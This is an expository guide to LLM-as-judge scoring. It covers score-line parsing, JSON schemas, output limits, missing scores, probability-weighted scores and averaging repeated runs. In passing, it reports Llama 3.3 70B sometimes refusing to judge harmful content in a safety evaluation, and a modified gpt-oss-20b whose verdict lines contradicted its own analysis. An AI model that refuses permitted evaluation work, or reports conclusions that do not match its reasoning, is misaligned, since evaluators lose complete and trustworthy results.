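The faithfulness prompt ends by asking for "SCORE: n" on its own line. The program that extracts the grade finds only what its author specified, so it can miss grades that a person could find in almost any output. Mistakes at this step can do more damage than poor judging. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that a single choice about the prompt, the output limit or how answers are read could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. Those benchmarks test models' answers rather than a judge model's grades, but in both cases a program must extract a short result from a longer text.

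### Finding the line

A careful program reads the output of the faithfulness prompt in six steps:

1. Check why the output ended. Providers usually report whether the model finished its reply or hit the length limit.
2. Discard any visible reasoning that comes before the reply.
3. Find every line that contains "SCORE:", a number and nothing else.
4. Take the last such line.
5. Check that the number is a whole number from 1 to 5.
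6. If any step fails, run the prompt again or record a failure. Save the full text either way.

The regular expression for step 3 is `^SCORE: ([0-9]+)$`. The `^` and `$` match the start and end of a line, and the part in parentheses captures the number.

A quicker program might search for "SCORE:" anywhere and read the first digit that directly follows it. This fails if the judge mentions a score in the middle of its analysis:

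> The source gives the vote as seven to four, which contradicts "unanimously". If the vote count were a minor detail, this would be SCORE: 4. But the story is about a divided council, so the error would mislead a reader.
>
> SCORE: 2

The quick program records a 4. Taking the last match instead gives the right score, 2.

It also fails if the judge copies the template without filling it in:

> The source contradicts the second claim, and the error would mislead a reader about the main point.
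>
> SCORE: n, where n is a whole number from 1 to 5

Here the quick program finds no score, while a more lenient one that accepts the last number in the output would wrongly record a 5. Berriche and colleagues found a real case in CyberMetric, a benchmark whose prompt shows a placeholder where the answer should go. The placeholder caused problems for four of their ten models. Gemma-4 copied it, two others produced mostly empty outputs, and one continued writing the instructions. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder.

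The third problem is an output that stops too early:

> 4\. If the closure is the main point, the vote count is a minor detail and the summary earns SCORE: 4. However, most of the article describes the

The first and last matches are both 4, although the judge was about to give reasons for a lower score. Step 3 rejects this output because the line contains other text, and step 1 shows why the output ended.

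The program also has to look for the result where the prompt told the model to write it. One task in the benchmark CTI-Bench tells the model to put a code describing a vulnerability's severity on the final line, but the official program takes the last such code anywhere in the response. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same outputs. The results differed in 30.4% of the cases where at least one rule found a code, and for one model they differed in 96.5% of such cases.

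An exact pattern has the opposite weakness of rejecting outputs that any reader would accept. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked 68 models whether a function (a short unit of program code) had a security flaw. The first line of the reply had to be "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". Ministral-3-8B often put its verdict in bold, so asterisks came between the colon and the word, and the pattern found no verdict for 14.1% of the functions. A pattern that allowed such markup missed 0.5%.

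Ignoring a few asterisks raised the model's result from 0.083 to 0.114. The result is the share of pairs in which a model flags the flawed version of a function and clears the repaired one. The best of the 68 models reached only 0.27, so a gain of 0.03 is not trivial.

### A parser with fallbacks

A parser is the part of a program that extracts the result from the text. One way to make it more tolerant is to give it several patterns in order of trustworthiness. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, did this for 16 small judge models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In most of their tests, the judge sees a question, the reference answer and a student's answer, and decides whether the student is correct. The parser tries six levels and stops at the first that matches:

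1. A boxed verdict, `\boxed{CORRECT}` or `\boxed{INCORRECT}`, which is the format the longer prompt requests.
2. A verdict in bold.
3. A labelled verdict, such as "verdict: correct".
4. A reply whose first word or first line is "correct" or "incorrect".
5. A sentence in a familiar form, such as "the solution is incorrect".
6. The last appearance of either word anywhere in the text.

If a level matches more than once, the last match counts. An output that matches nothing gets the label "Undefined". The same parser can therefore read either a one-word reply or a long analysis.

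However, a match at a higher level takes priority over a later match at a lower one. If a judge writes "Incorrect" in bold next to one step of the student's work and ends with "Verdict: correct", the parser returns "incorrect". The sixth level is even riskier because, under the rules above, "I do not think this is correct" would count as a verdict of "correct". So would an analysis that hit its length limit just after "the first two steps are correct".

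Laddha and colleagues use a similar parser for scores from 1 to 5. It looks for a boxed number, then a bold one, then one in double brackets, then a labelled one. If it finds none of these, it takes the last whole number in the permitted range. With the faithfulness prompt, this could pick up the "4" from the heading of step 4. A project that uses fallbacks should record which rule produced each result. If many results come from the last rule, the prompt probably needs revising.

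When the judges had room for analysis, the six-level parser could read the verdicts of 13 of the 16 at least 99% of the time. The lowest rate was 95.3%, for the smallest model. But a readable verdict can be wrong. When LLaMA-3.2-1B had to answer in a single word, the parser could read 94% of its verdicts, but only 43% of all its judgements were right.

### Free text and JSON

Many projects ask for JSON instead of a result line. JSON is a standard format for labelled data, and a judge's output might look like this:

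`{"analysis": "The vote count is wrong ...", "score": 2}`

A standard library can decode the whole object and give the program each field by name, which is convenient when a judge returns ten verdicts at once. But one missing bracket or stray quotation mark can make every field unreadable, whereas a judge that writes free text only has to get one line right.

| Format | What it makes easy | How it fails |
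|---|---|---|
| Free text with a result line | The judge can write its analysis in any form | The line is missing, copied from the template or decorated |
| JSON requested in the prompt | Reading many fields at once | One small error can lose the whole object |
| JSON enforced by the provider | Guaranteeing the form of a finished output | The output hits its limit, or the judge gives a valid score it has no basis for |

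Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared four formats requested in the prompt, using 15 items and 37 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put a verdict in double brackets and reliably included a valid JSON object somewhere in the output. Few consistently returned only JSON. Asking for an explanation with the verdict at the end gave mixed results, which suggests that a distinctive marker helps a program find the verdict more than a fixed position does.

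The study also shows how a parser can determine which models look usable. Biskupski and Kleber dropped models that produced valid JSON less than 90% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro often left out closing brackets or put spaces in field names, but the researchers wanted to keep such a prominent model, so they changed the parser to accept its errors.

For more recent models, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, report how often the output follows the format exactly and how often a tolerant parser can recover the verdicts. Twelve judges from 2024 and 2025 compared pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria. The table shows results for prompts that asked for all five verdicts at once and allowed no other text:

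| Judge | Outputs in the exact format (%) | Verdicts recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.6 | 99.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.7 | 97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 87.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 31.6 | 62.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 76.9 | 90.5 |

Some judges seem to have had trouble following the ban on other text. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged one criterion per call, it followed the exact format 72.9% of the time without an explanation and 99.9% of the time when the prompt asked for a short explanation first. The average across the twelve judges rose from 74.4% to 81.3%, although DeepSeek-V3 and two of the Llama models did worse with explanations.

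The wording of the prompt also mattered when Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions. On the English items, Qwen2.5-7B gave valid verdicts 99.4% of the time with the first version, 31.3% with the second and 20.6% with the third. The rate for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B rose instead, from 43.3% to 85.3% and then 100%. The second and third versions show "A/B/Tie" where the verdict should go, and the parser rejects a copied "A/B/Tie", which may explain the smaller model's failures but not the larger one's. Because missing verdicts counted as errors, Qwen2.5-7B's score for agreement with people fell from 31.6 to 9.3 out of 100, though most of that fall probably has little to do with its judgement.

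Most current models are good at producing JSON. *EHR-BENCH* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models decide whether candidates suited a job. For each of 872 pairs of a CV and a job description, the model returned a verdict and an analysis in JSON. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced JSON that the parser could decode 97.8% to 100% of the time, but MiniMax-M3 did so only 34.2% of the time.

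Yang and colleagues then searched MiniMax-M3's outputs for the verdict with a simple pattern, ignoring the broken JSON around it. They found exactly one verdict in every output, and 70.1% of these matched the reference. The model's official score was 27.2%, which put it last by more than 30 points. With the recovered verdicts, it would have beaten three of the other models, even if every verdict the parser couldn't read from those three were counted as correct.

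### Formats that the provider enforces

Some providers can enforce a format while the model is writing. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields and their permitted values, and the system blocks every token that would break it. After `"score":`, a schema for the faithfulness prompt would allow only the numbers 1 to 5. A finished output then never contains a copied template, a bold number or a missing bracket.

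However, enforcing a schema can hide cases where none of the permitted verdicts fit. Biskupski and Kleber asked models to label pairs of statements "similar" or "not_similar", and three models sometimes replied "somewhat_similar". A schema would have forced those models to give one of the two permitted verdicts, leaving no record that they would otherwise have given a third.

Cichoń and Dmitruk ran into this problem without any enforcement. They asked other models to read each security analysis and fill in a true-or-false field for whether the analysis concluded that the function was vulnerable. Some of the analyses were empty because the original model had produced no output. Grok 4.3 received 86 of these and answered "not vulnerable" every time.

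A schema can avoid this by including a value such as "cannot assess", but many don't. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a formal mathematical statement means the same as the original text. The model must answer "aligned" or "misaligned" and may not abstain. However, when GPT-6 Astra prepared the benchmark's reference labels, cases it was unsure about went to a human annotator. Someone who uses a judge model for real decisions would usually want uncertain cases to go to a human too.

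Enforcement might also make the grades worse. A schema that puts the score first makes the judge choose it before writing the analysis, which can change the score considerably, as an earlier section described. Blocking tokens might also push a model into wording that leads to a worse grade.

The evidence on this is indirect because the available experiments restrict what judges may write but don't test enforcement separately. Laddha and colleagues tested the tightest restriction, comparing one-word answers of at most 10 tokens with written analyses of up to 8,192 tokens. Of the 13 judges that could do both, eight judged maths more accurately with one word, and eight judged general questions more accurately with an analysis. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, fell from 94.6% to 71.4% when it had to answer in one word.

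The judges were given the reference answer, so marking a maths answer mostly meant comparing two numbers. That needs little space for analysis, while the pronoun questions apparently need more. The two prompts also differed in other ways, and some Qwen judges used their built-in reasoning only with the longer one. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a provider enforced JSON with a full analysis field before the score.

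Mikhailov and colleagues' results suggest that changing the format can appear to improve judgement when it only makes the verdicts easier to read. Asking for explanations before the five verdicts raised agreement with people by an average of 1.4 points across all twelve judges, but there was no gain for the seven judges that reliably gave valid verdicts in every condition.

Anyone deciding whether to enforce a format can grade a few hundred items with and without it and compare each set with human grades, counting missing scores separately. Another option is to let the judge write its analysis freely and have a second model copy the result into JSON, though the second model can misread what the judge wrote.

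### When the line and the analysis disagree

Cichoń and Dmitruk measured how often such misreadings happen. They used Llama-3.3-70B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B to identify the conclusion of each output from all 68 models, based on its full text. Where there was a verdict line, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B each matched it in 99.9% of samples for the median model, and gpt-oss-120b matched it in 96.8%. Replacing the parser with a model reader changed a model's result on the function pairs by a median of only 0.001.

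This was a fairly easy test because the model wrote the verdict line before its analysis, and the readers presumably saw that line along with the rest. A line at the end of a long analysis may match the text less closely, for instance if the model's assessment changes partway through.

The disagreements were concentrated in a few models. One was a version of gpt-oss-20b modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Its verdict lines marked both versions of the function as vulnerable in 99% of pairs, but the readers agreed with those lines only 63% to 66% of the time. Its result rose from 0.006 with the parser to between 0.16 and 0.18 with the readers. Since all three readers produced similar results, the model's analysis probably distinguished between the two versions even though its verdict line did not.

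Other disagreements probably came from a reader's mistakes. When gpt-oss-120b disagreed with a verdict line, it almost always interpreted the analysis as "vulnerable" when the line read "not vulnerable". Perhaps it treated any mention of a possible weakness as a finding. Of its 728 disagreements with Qwen3.6-27B, 450 were about repaired functions, for which "not vulnerable" is the right answer. Using gpt-oss-120b as the reader cut GPT-5.2's result from 0.111 to 0.064 and GLM-4.7-Flash's from 0.132 to 0.057. The other two readers changed the results for the Qwen3.6 models by at most 0.03.

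Readers are least useful on outputs with no verdict line, which is where a project most needs them. They returned a verdict for nearly all of the roughly 5,200 such outputs, split about evenly between the two answers, though many of these outputs may have contained no conclusion. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend using a fixed parser to take the result from a required line, and reporting how often a reader disagrees with that result. A project with thousands of outputs could run the reader on a sample of a few hundred and have a person check the disagreements.

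### Output limits

An output that hits its length limit loses its closing line first. Moving the line to the top doesn't always help, because many models reason before they reply and that reasoning usually counts towards the limit. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked for the verdict first, yet GPT-5.2 produced no verdict line in 19.3% of samples with a limit of 1,024 tokens. That rate fell to 0.6% at 4,096 tokens and zero at 32,768.

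Other models needed a higher token limit. DeepSeek-R1 left out the result line in 11.0% of samples with a limit of 4,096 tokens and in 0.6% with a limit of 32,768. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of tokens in 10% of its samples even at the higher limit. A limit that works for one judge can therefore be too low for another with the same prompt.

The missing lines had a less certain effect on the result. GPT-5.2 judged 90 pairs at both the lowest and the highest limit, and its result on them rose from 0.067 to 0.089. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.022 to +0.067, so 90 pairs are too few to tell whether the lowest limit did any harm.

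A very low token limit can produce a meaningless score. SecEval, another of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, allows five tokens for an answer given as a letter. The service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected every request and returned an error message. The scoring program searched these messages for answer letters, found a few by accident and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

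Stop sequences can have the same effect. A stop sequence is a piece of text that ends the output as soon as the model writes it. RedSage-Bench uses a line break, which is reasonable for a model that answers on one line. Qwen3.6 writes a line break in its reasoning before it answers, so its outputs contained no answer. Removing the stop sequence, allowing enough tokens and discarding the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points. With the faithfulness prompt, stopping at a line break would end most outputs in step 1.

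An output cut off at its length limit will often be cut off again if the prompt is rerun with the same limit. It makes more sense to raise the limit for the second attempt and record the retry. Repeating the prompt until a result line parses also favours shorter analyses, whose scores may differ.

### What to do with missing scores

Some scores will still be missing. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 summaries from 1 to 5. The program reads 900 scores, which average 4.0. The other 100 outputs have no readable score but would have averaged 2.0. The average for all 1,000 summaries would then be (900 × 4.0 + 100 × 2.0) / 1,000 = 3.8.

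| Treatment of the 100 missing scores | Reported average |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4.0 |
| Count each as 0 | 3.6 |
| Count each as 1, the lowest score on the scale | 3.7 |
| Recover the real scores | 3.8 |

Leaving unscored items out of the average is harmless only if they resemble the rest, and often they don't. A summary with many errors calls for a longer analysis, which is more likely to reach the length limit. Biskupski and Kleber found that some models, particularly Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally refused to judge harmful content. In a safety test, leaving out the items a model refused to judge could remove the worst ones from the average.

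Without the real scores, a reader can still calculate how wrong the average could be. If all 100 missing scores were 1s, the average would be 3.7, and if they were all 5s, it would be 4.1. The width of this range is the share of missing scores times the length of the scale, or 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If a second system averages 3.9 with no missing scores, these data don't show which system is better.

A score can depend almost entirely on how unreadable answers are counted. In a CTI-Bench task with 1,000 questions, the parser could read only two of Gemma-4's answers, and both were right. The official method leaves out unreadable answers and so gives the model 100.0%, while counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. The model scored 70.9% once Berriche and colleagues had standardised the prompts, settings and reading of answers, so neither figure is close to what it can do. When 998 of 1,000 answers are unreadable,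 the prompt or the parser needs fixing.

Rules for unusable answers also differ within a single project. Laddha and colleagues count an unreadable correct/incorrect verdict as wrong but leave out an unreadable score from 1 to 5. EHR-Bench skips empty outputs on most tasks but gives zero to a ranking that omits or repeats an item. GLM-5.3 got zero for this reason on 43 of 361 rankings of jobs for a candidate. On another EHR-Bench task, a yes/no decision about whether a candidate suits a job, an invalid answer counts as "no", so the model gets credit for it if the candidate is unsuitable.

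How to treat missing scores depends on what the results are for. Someone who wants to know how good the summaries are should try to recover the missing scores, by rerunning the judge or asking a person, and report the possible range for any that remain missing. If the goal is to choose a judge for an automated system, a missing score should count as a failure, because the system will have no grade to act on. In both cases, readers need to know how many scores were missing and how they were handled.

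## Turning the model's output into a number

A judge model assigns a probability to each possible score, but a parser that reads "SCORE: 4" recovers only the score the model wrote. A program can use that score as the grade, average the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, or run the prompt several times and average the written scores.

The average computed from the probabilities is the probability-weighted score:

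$$S = \sum_i s_i \, p(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a score on the scale and $p(s_i)$ is the probability the model gives it. Suppose a judge grades two summaries for faithfulness:

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Summary B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |

For A, the sum is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.1. For B, it is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.7. If the model always writes its most likely token, both summaries get the same score, 4.

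If the model instead samples each score from these probabilities, scoring each summary once puts A ahead 47% of the time, B ahead 17% and the two level 36%. Over many runs, the averages approach 4.1 for A and 3.7 for B. The weighted score therefore gives in one call what repeated sampling only approximates, as long as the text before the score is the same in every run. That condition fails when the model writes an analysis first, because the analysis varies between runs.

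The same idea works for yes/no criteria. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes", does the same for "no", and divides the "yes" total by the sum of the two. A written verdict leaves out this probability, so a "yes" at 51% looks the same as a "yes" at 99%.

### Weighted scores compared with written scores

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its mode, the most likely score. It covered judges that score one item, compare two or rank a list. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

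Ties probably explain part of this, because written scores often bunch on a few levels. Weighted scores almost never tie exactly, so they order nearly every pair, and the result improves as long as that order is right more often than not.

JudgeMoE (Liu et al., 2026) tested this again on 30 combinations of dataset and model, with scales from 1–3 up to 1–100. The weighted score had the higher rank correlation with human labels in most runs. The paper left out runs where the rank correlation was undefined, such as those where a judge gave every item the same score. The written score can't rank items in such a run, but the weighted score may still separate them, so leaving these runs out probably understates the weighted score's advantage.

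G-Eval, the method from Liu and colleagues at Microsoft that made weighted scores popular, also does well with small judges. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, compared it with plain scoring from the same prompt. The table shows average rank correlations with human ratings:

| Judge | Material | Plain score | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
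| Mistral 7B | News summaries | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | Conversations | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | Stories | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3 8B | News summaries | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3 8B | Conversations | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3 8B | Stories | 0.25 | 0.38 |

However, a weighted score such as 3.7 has no level description. If a summary needs a 4 to be published, A passes and B fails, even though 4 is the most likely score for both. Anyone who switches to weighted scores has to choose the pass mark again, preferably by checking some items near it by hand.

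The probabilities describe the model's next token. They may not match how often the judge is right (a later section covers calibration) or how human graders' scores would be distributed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) train judges to match the human distribution of scores.

### Written reasoning narrows the distribution

Written analysis makes weighted scores less useful because it narrows the distribution they are calculated from. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o reasoned in writing before its judgement, the standard deviation of its distribution on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039. Scoring without the reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons.

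In the library summary example, suppose that six out of ten analyses call the wrong vote count a minor detail, which leads to a 4, and the other four call it misleading, which leads to a 2. A judge that scores without writing an analysis first might give a probability of 0.6 to the 4 and 0.4 to the 2, for a weighted score of 3.2. A judge that writes its analysis first has already chosen one reading when it reaches the result line, so it gives nearly all the probability to either the 4 or the 2, and the weighted score is nearly the same as the written one.

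The summary's score is still as uncertain as before, but the uncertainty now comes from the analysis, so the probabilities at the result line don't show it. Only a second or third run, with a new analysis, would show that the score could have been a 2.

The example also shows why weighted scores are better for ranking items than for describing them. A score of 3.2 is closest to level 3, which in the faithfulness prompt means two or more minor errors, and that description is wrong on either reading.

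When small judges had to choose directly between two answers, the result reversed and written reasoning helped, in one case by a wide margin. Position bias is a possible reason, since a small model that must choose without reasoning first may decide largely by the order of the answers. In SAGE, too, most judges contradicted themselves more often on easy pairs when they gave no explanation.

It is less clear whether the finding holds for current reasoning models. GPT-4o reasons in writing only when a prompt asks it to, while newer models are trained to reason before they reply. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking made judges more accurate, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. But the Jayarao study compared written verdicts, so its baseline did not use the probabilities that reasoning narrows. Its gains were also largest on questions with a checkable answer.

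Reasoning seems to help less with matters of taste or interpretation. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that explicit or high-effort reasoning lowered the performance of leading proprietary models on most of the subjective tasks it tested. A model should therefore probably reason before it grades a mathematical proof, but it may grade how moving a story is just as well without reasoning. None of these studies compared weighted and written scores from a current reasoning model, so applying this advice to weighted scores is still a guess.

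Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that a single comparison of two answers is noisy even when the judge reasons first. Their remedy is to generate several independent outputs, each with its own reasoning, and combine the ratings. They also found that a simple majority vote gives inconsistent results when ties are allowed. A majority vote treats six votes out of ten the same as ten out of ten, even though the narrower result may mean the answers are about equally good.

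### Research papers scored from one to four stars

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, has compared these methods on a much larger scale, for scoring journal articles. His material comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national review that helps decide how Britain distributes research funding. REF panels give one star to nationally recognised work, two to internationally recognised work, three to internationally excellent work and four to world-leading work.

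In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score 96,800 articles from the 2021 REF five times each, using only the title and abstract. The REF has destroyed the scores of individual articles, so the researchers compared the model's scores with the average score of the department that submitted each article. Good departments also submit weaker papers, which lowers all the correlations, but the comparison can still show which scoring method works best.

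To get weighted scores, they asked for a score and nothing else, and requested the five most likely tokens at each position. In one reply, the model wrote "3". The interface returned these log probabilities for the numbers it could have written there:

| Token | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.0032 | 0.99678 |
| 2 | −5.7532 | 0.00317 |
| 4 | −9.8782 | 0.00005 |

Raising *e* to the power of each log probability gives the last column. The program ignored the other two tokens in the top five, a space and the word "three". It divided the three remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they added up to 1, and computed a weighted score of 2.997.

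Even a difference of 0.003 in weighted score can help to order thousands of articles that all have a written score of 3. These small differences are not perfectly stable, though. Another article got a written score of 3 in all five runs, while its weighted score varied between 3.08 and 3.18.

Thelwall and Yang also tried prompting the model for a percentage chance for each of the four levels. This worked much worse than asking for a score. In the health and life sciences, more than half the replies gave the same percentages, 10, 20, 40 and 30, which would give all those articles a weighted score of 2.9. The percentages also didn't match how often the model gave each score. Where the reply gave a 40% chance of three stars, more than 90% of the model's scores were three stars. Nearly every reply also included a 10% chance of one star, a score the model never gave.

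The scores weighted by token probabilities had the highest correlation in 24 of the 34 fields, which together hold 98% of the articles. The improvement over the standard method was small, and the weighted scores were best in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields.

The standard method let the model discuss the article before scoring it. A short prompt without that discussion produced worse written scores, but weighting them by probability made them better than the standard method's. Thelwall and Yang suggest running the short prompt five times and averaging the weighted scores.

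Averaging repeated scores helps with many models. In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025) tested several models on 2,780 health and life sciences articles. The average of five runs ranked the articles better than a single score in all 16 comparisons. Reasoning models had no clear advantage over similar-sized models without reasoning and took roughly five to ten times as long. The researchers suggest this may be because an abstract contains too little to reason about.

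The reasoning models spread their average scores more widely across the articles. Wang and colleagues found a narrowing in the range of possible scores for a single item. Both can be true, because a judge that puts nearly all its probability on one score for each article can still give different articles very different scores.

Better rankings don't mean more accurate scores. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) gives this made-up example:

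| Article | Human score | Five model scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 |
| D | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

The averages rank the four articles in the right order, although each article's most common score is 3 and only B's average is correct. A research manager could use such averages to decide which papers to read first, but reporting D as almost internationally excellent would be a serious mistake.

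### When the provider hides the probabilities

Some providers don't return token probabilities, and Google's Gemini was one of them when Thelwall and Yang wrote in 2025. Others return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, such as the top 20 in the commercial interface that *Auditing the Judge* examined. Twenty tokens are plenty for a five-level scale, but on a scale from 0 to 100 a program may miss many of the less likely scores.

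The usual substitute is to run the prompt several times and average the written scores. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, has to be above zero. Otherwise the runs will be nearly identical, and their average will show little about the other scores the model might have given.

A few samples may be a poor substitute with a small, noisy judge. Lawrence and colleagues had a model write five reference summaries of each article, from very bad to very good. Their judge, Llama-3 8B, then decided whether the summary it was grading was better than, worse than or similar to each one. They computed the score once from the probabilities of these three answers and once from sampled answers:

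| How they obtained the judge's answers | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 sample | 0.094 |
| 3 samples | 0.147 |
| 10 samples | 0.212 |
| 100 samples | 0.309 |
| 1,000 samples | 0.364 |
| Token probabilities | 0.374 |

Ten samples gave little more than half the correlation that the probabilities gave, and even a thousand didn't quite match them. Thelwall and Mohammadi's results with five runs suggest that judges need fewer samples when they vary less between runs.

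Another option is to allow fractions. In the study with the four-article example, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored articles under 58 similar prompts. With one prompt that produced only whole numbers, it gave three stars to 2,643 of 2,780 articles. Prompts that allowed "a value between" produced 14 to 18 different scores, which tended to correlate more strongly with Thelwall's own. The improvement wasn't always large, and Thelwall is not an expert in any of the articles' six fields.

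The same study found that averaging scores over differently worded prompts worked well for every model it tested. Gemma's correlation with Thelwall's scores ranged from 0.176 to 0.279 across prompts that had the same meaning but small differences in wording. The best wordings for Gemma were close to the worst for a small ChatGPT model, so a prompt tuned for one model may not suit another.

### How much averaging helps

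The Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts the reliability of an average over $k$ runs from the reliability of one run, $r_1$:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Reliability here means the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between items. If it is 0.60 for one run, 0.60 of the variance comes from the items and 0.40 is noise. Averaging five independent runs divides the noise variance by five, to 0.08, and leaves the item variance unchanged. The new reliability is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.08) = 0.88, which matches the formula.

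| Runs | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

The second run adds 0.15, while the last ten of the twenty runs add only 0.03 in total. Three to five runs are a sensible compromise for most uses of a judge like this one.

Some judges need fewer runs. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had three models score 996 short answers from 0 to 4, three times each. For the GPT model, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.935 for one run and 0.977 for the average of three. (These figures fit the Spearman–Brown formula exactly, but only because this type of ICC uses the same formula for averages, so they don't test it.) The model's runs agreed exactly only 36% of the time, and the average difference was 0.24 points. Averaging would be worthwhile if a quarter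 of a point could change a student's grade.

It matters even less for the average of a large benchmark, where noise in individual scores largely cancels out. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions that call for a list, had a judge re-score three models' answers to 9,045 questions five times. Each model's overall score varied by at most 0.0017, although 10% to 14% of individual answers didn't get the same score in all five runs. One run of such a judge is therefore enough for comparing models, but less reliable for deciding about a single answer.

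Averaging reduces random error but leaves any bias that the runs share. Thelwall had given about 1% of the articles one star, but Gemma never gave an article fewer than two in more than 1.6 million requests, so averaging more runs could not bring a score below two.

The Spearman–Brown formula doesn't reveal such a bias, because it treats anything that repeats from run to run as a real difference between items. Suppose only 0.40 of the 0.60 in the example comes from how faithful the summaries are, and 0.20 comes from a consistent preference for fluent ones. If fluency and faithfulness are unrelated, the correlation between the judge's scores and actual faithfulness is √(0.40 / 1.00) = 0.63 for one run and √(0.40 / 0.68) = 0.77 for the average of five. As the number of runs grows, reliability approaches 1, but the correlation never exceeds √(0.40 / 0.60) = 0.82.

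For Jayarao and colleagues' non-thinking judges, combining the outputs of repeated runs tripled the computation but raised the largest judge's average accuracy by only 0.9 points. The gain may have been small because a majority vote can't correct a judge that prefers the wrong answer for the same reason every time.

Changing something between runs can turn part of a shared bias into noise that averages out. Rewording the prompt does this for biases that depend on the wording, and reordering the levels does it for position bias. Using several judge models can do it for biases that differ between models, but including weaker judges may hurt the result more than the variety helps. When Liu and colleagues pooled six small judges with equal weights, the average rank correlation with human labels was 0.304, below the 0.341 of the best single judge in each test.

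JudgeMoE instead learns from human-labelled examples how much weight to give each judge on each item, and combines the full distributions before computing a weighted score. It reached 0.383. Its lead over the best single judge was not statistically clear in the original ten tests, but across 16 tests it was clear and averaged 0.039. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows in advance which judge will be best. A fixed pool that gave less weight to judges with large or strongly correlated errors reached 0.341. Both methods need human scores to set the weights, because a mistake that all the judges make can't be detected from their scores alone.

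## Whether the score stays the same when nothing relevant changes

Averaging over several runs reduces the noise from repeating the same prompt, but a score can also change when someone rewords the prompt, the provider replaces the judge model with a newer version, or the graded text looks different but has the same content. Ideally, none of these would change the score, because none of them changes the quality of the work.

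### Identical reruns

Many teams try to make a judge repeatable by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much variation remains. Four judges on Google's cloud platform each graded answers from ten models, grading every answer ten times. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges decided whether each answer was better than, worse than, or tied with a fixed reference answer. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer from 1 to 10.

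Earlier sections used "flip rate" for the share of items whose verdict changes between runs. Ayyagari uses the term for the chance that two runs disagree. For item $i$ with $R$ runs, this is the share of all pairs of runs with different verdicts:

$$f_i = \frac{1}{\binom{R}{2}} \sum_{r<r'} \mathbb{1}\big[V_i^{(r)} \neq V_i^{(r')}\big]$$

$V_i^{(r)}$ is the verdict in run $r$, and the sum counts the pairs that disagree. Suppose ten runs give seven wins and three losses. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them consist of a win and a loss, so the item's flip rate is 21/45, or 47%. A benchmark's flip rate is the average over all its items. The conditional flip rate averages only the items whose verdict changed at least once.

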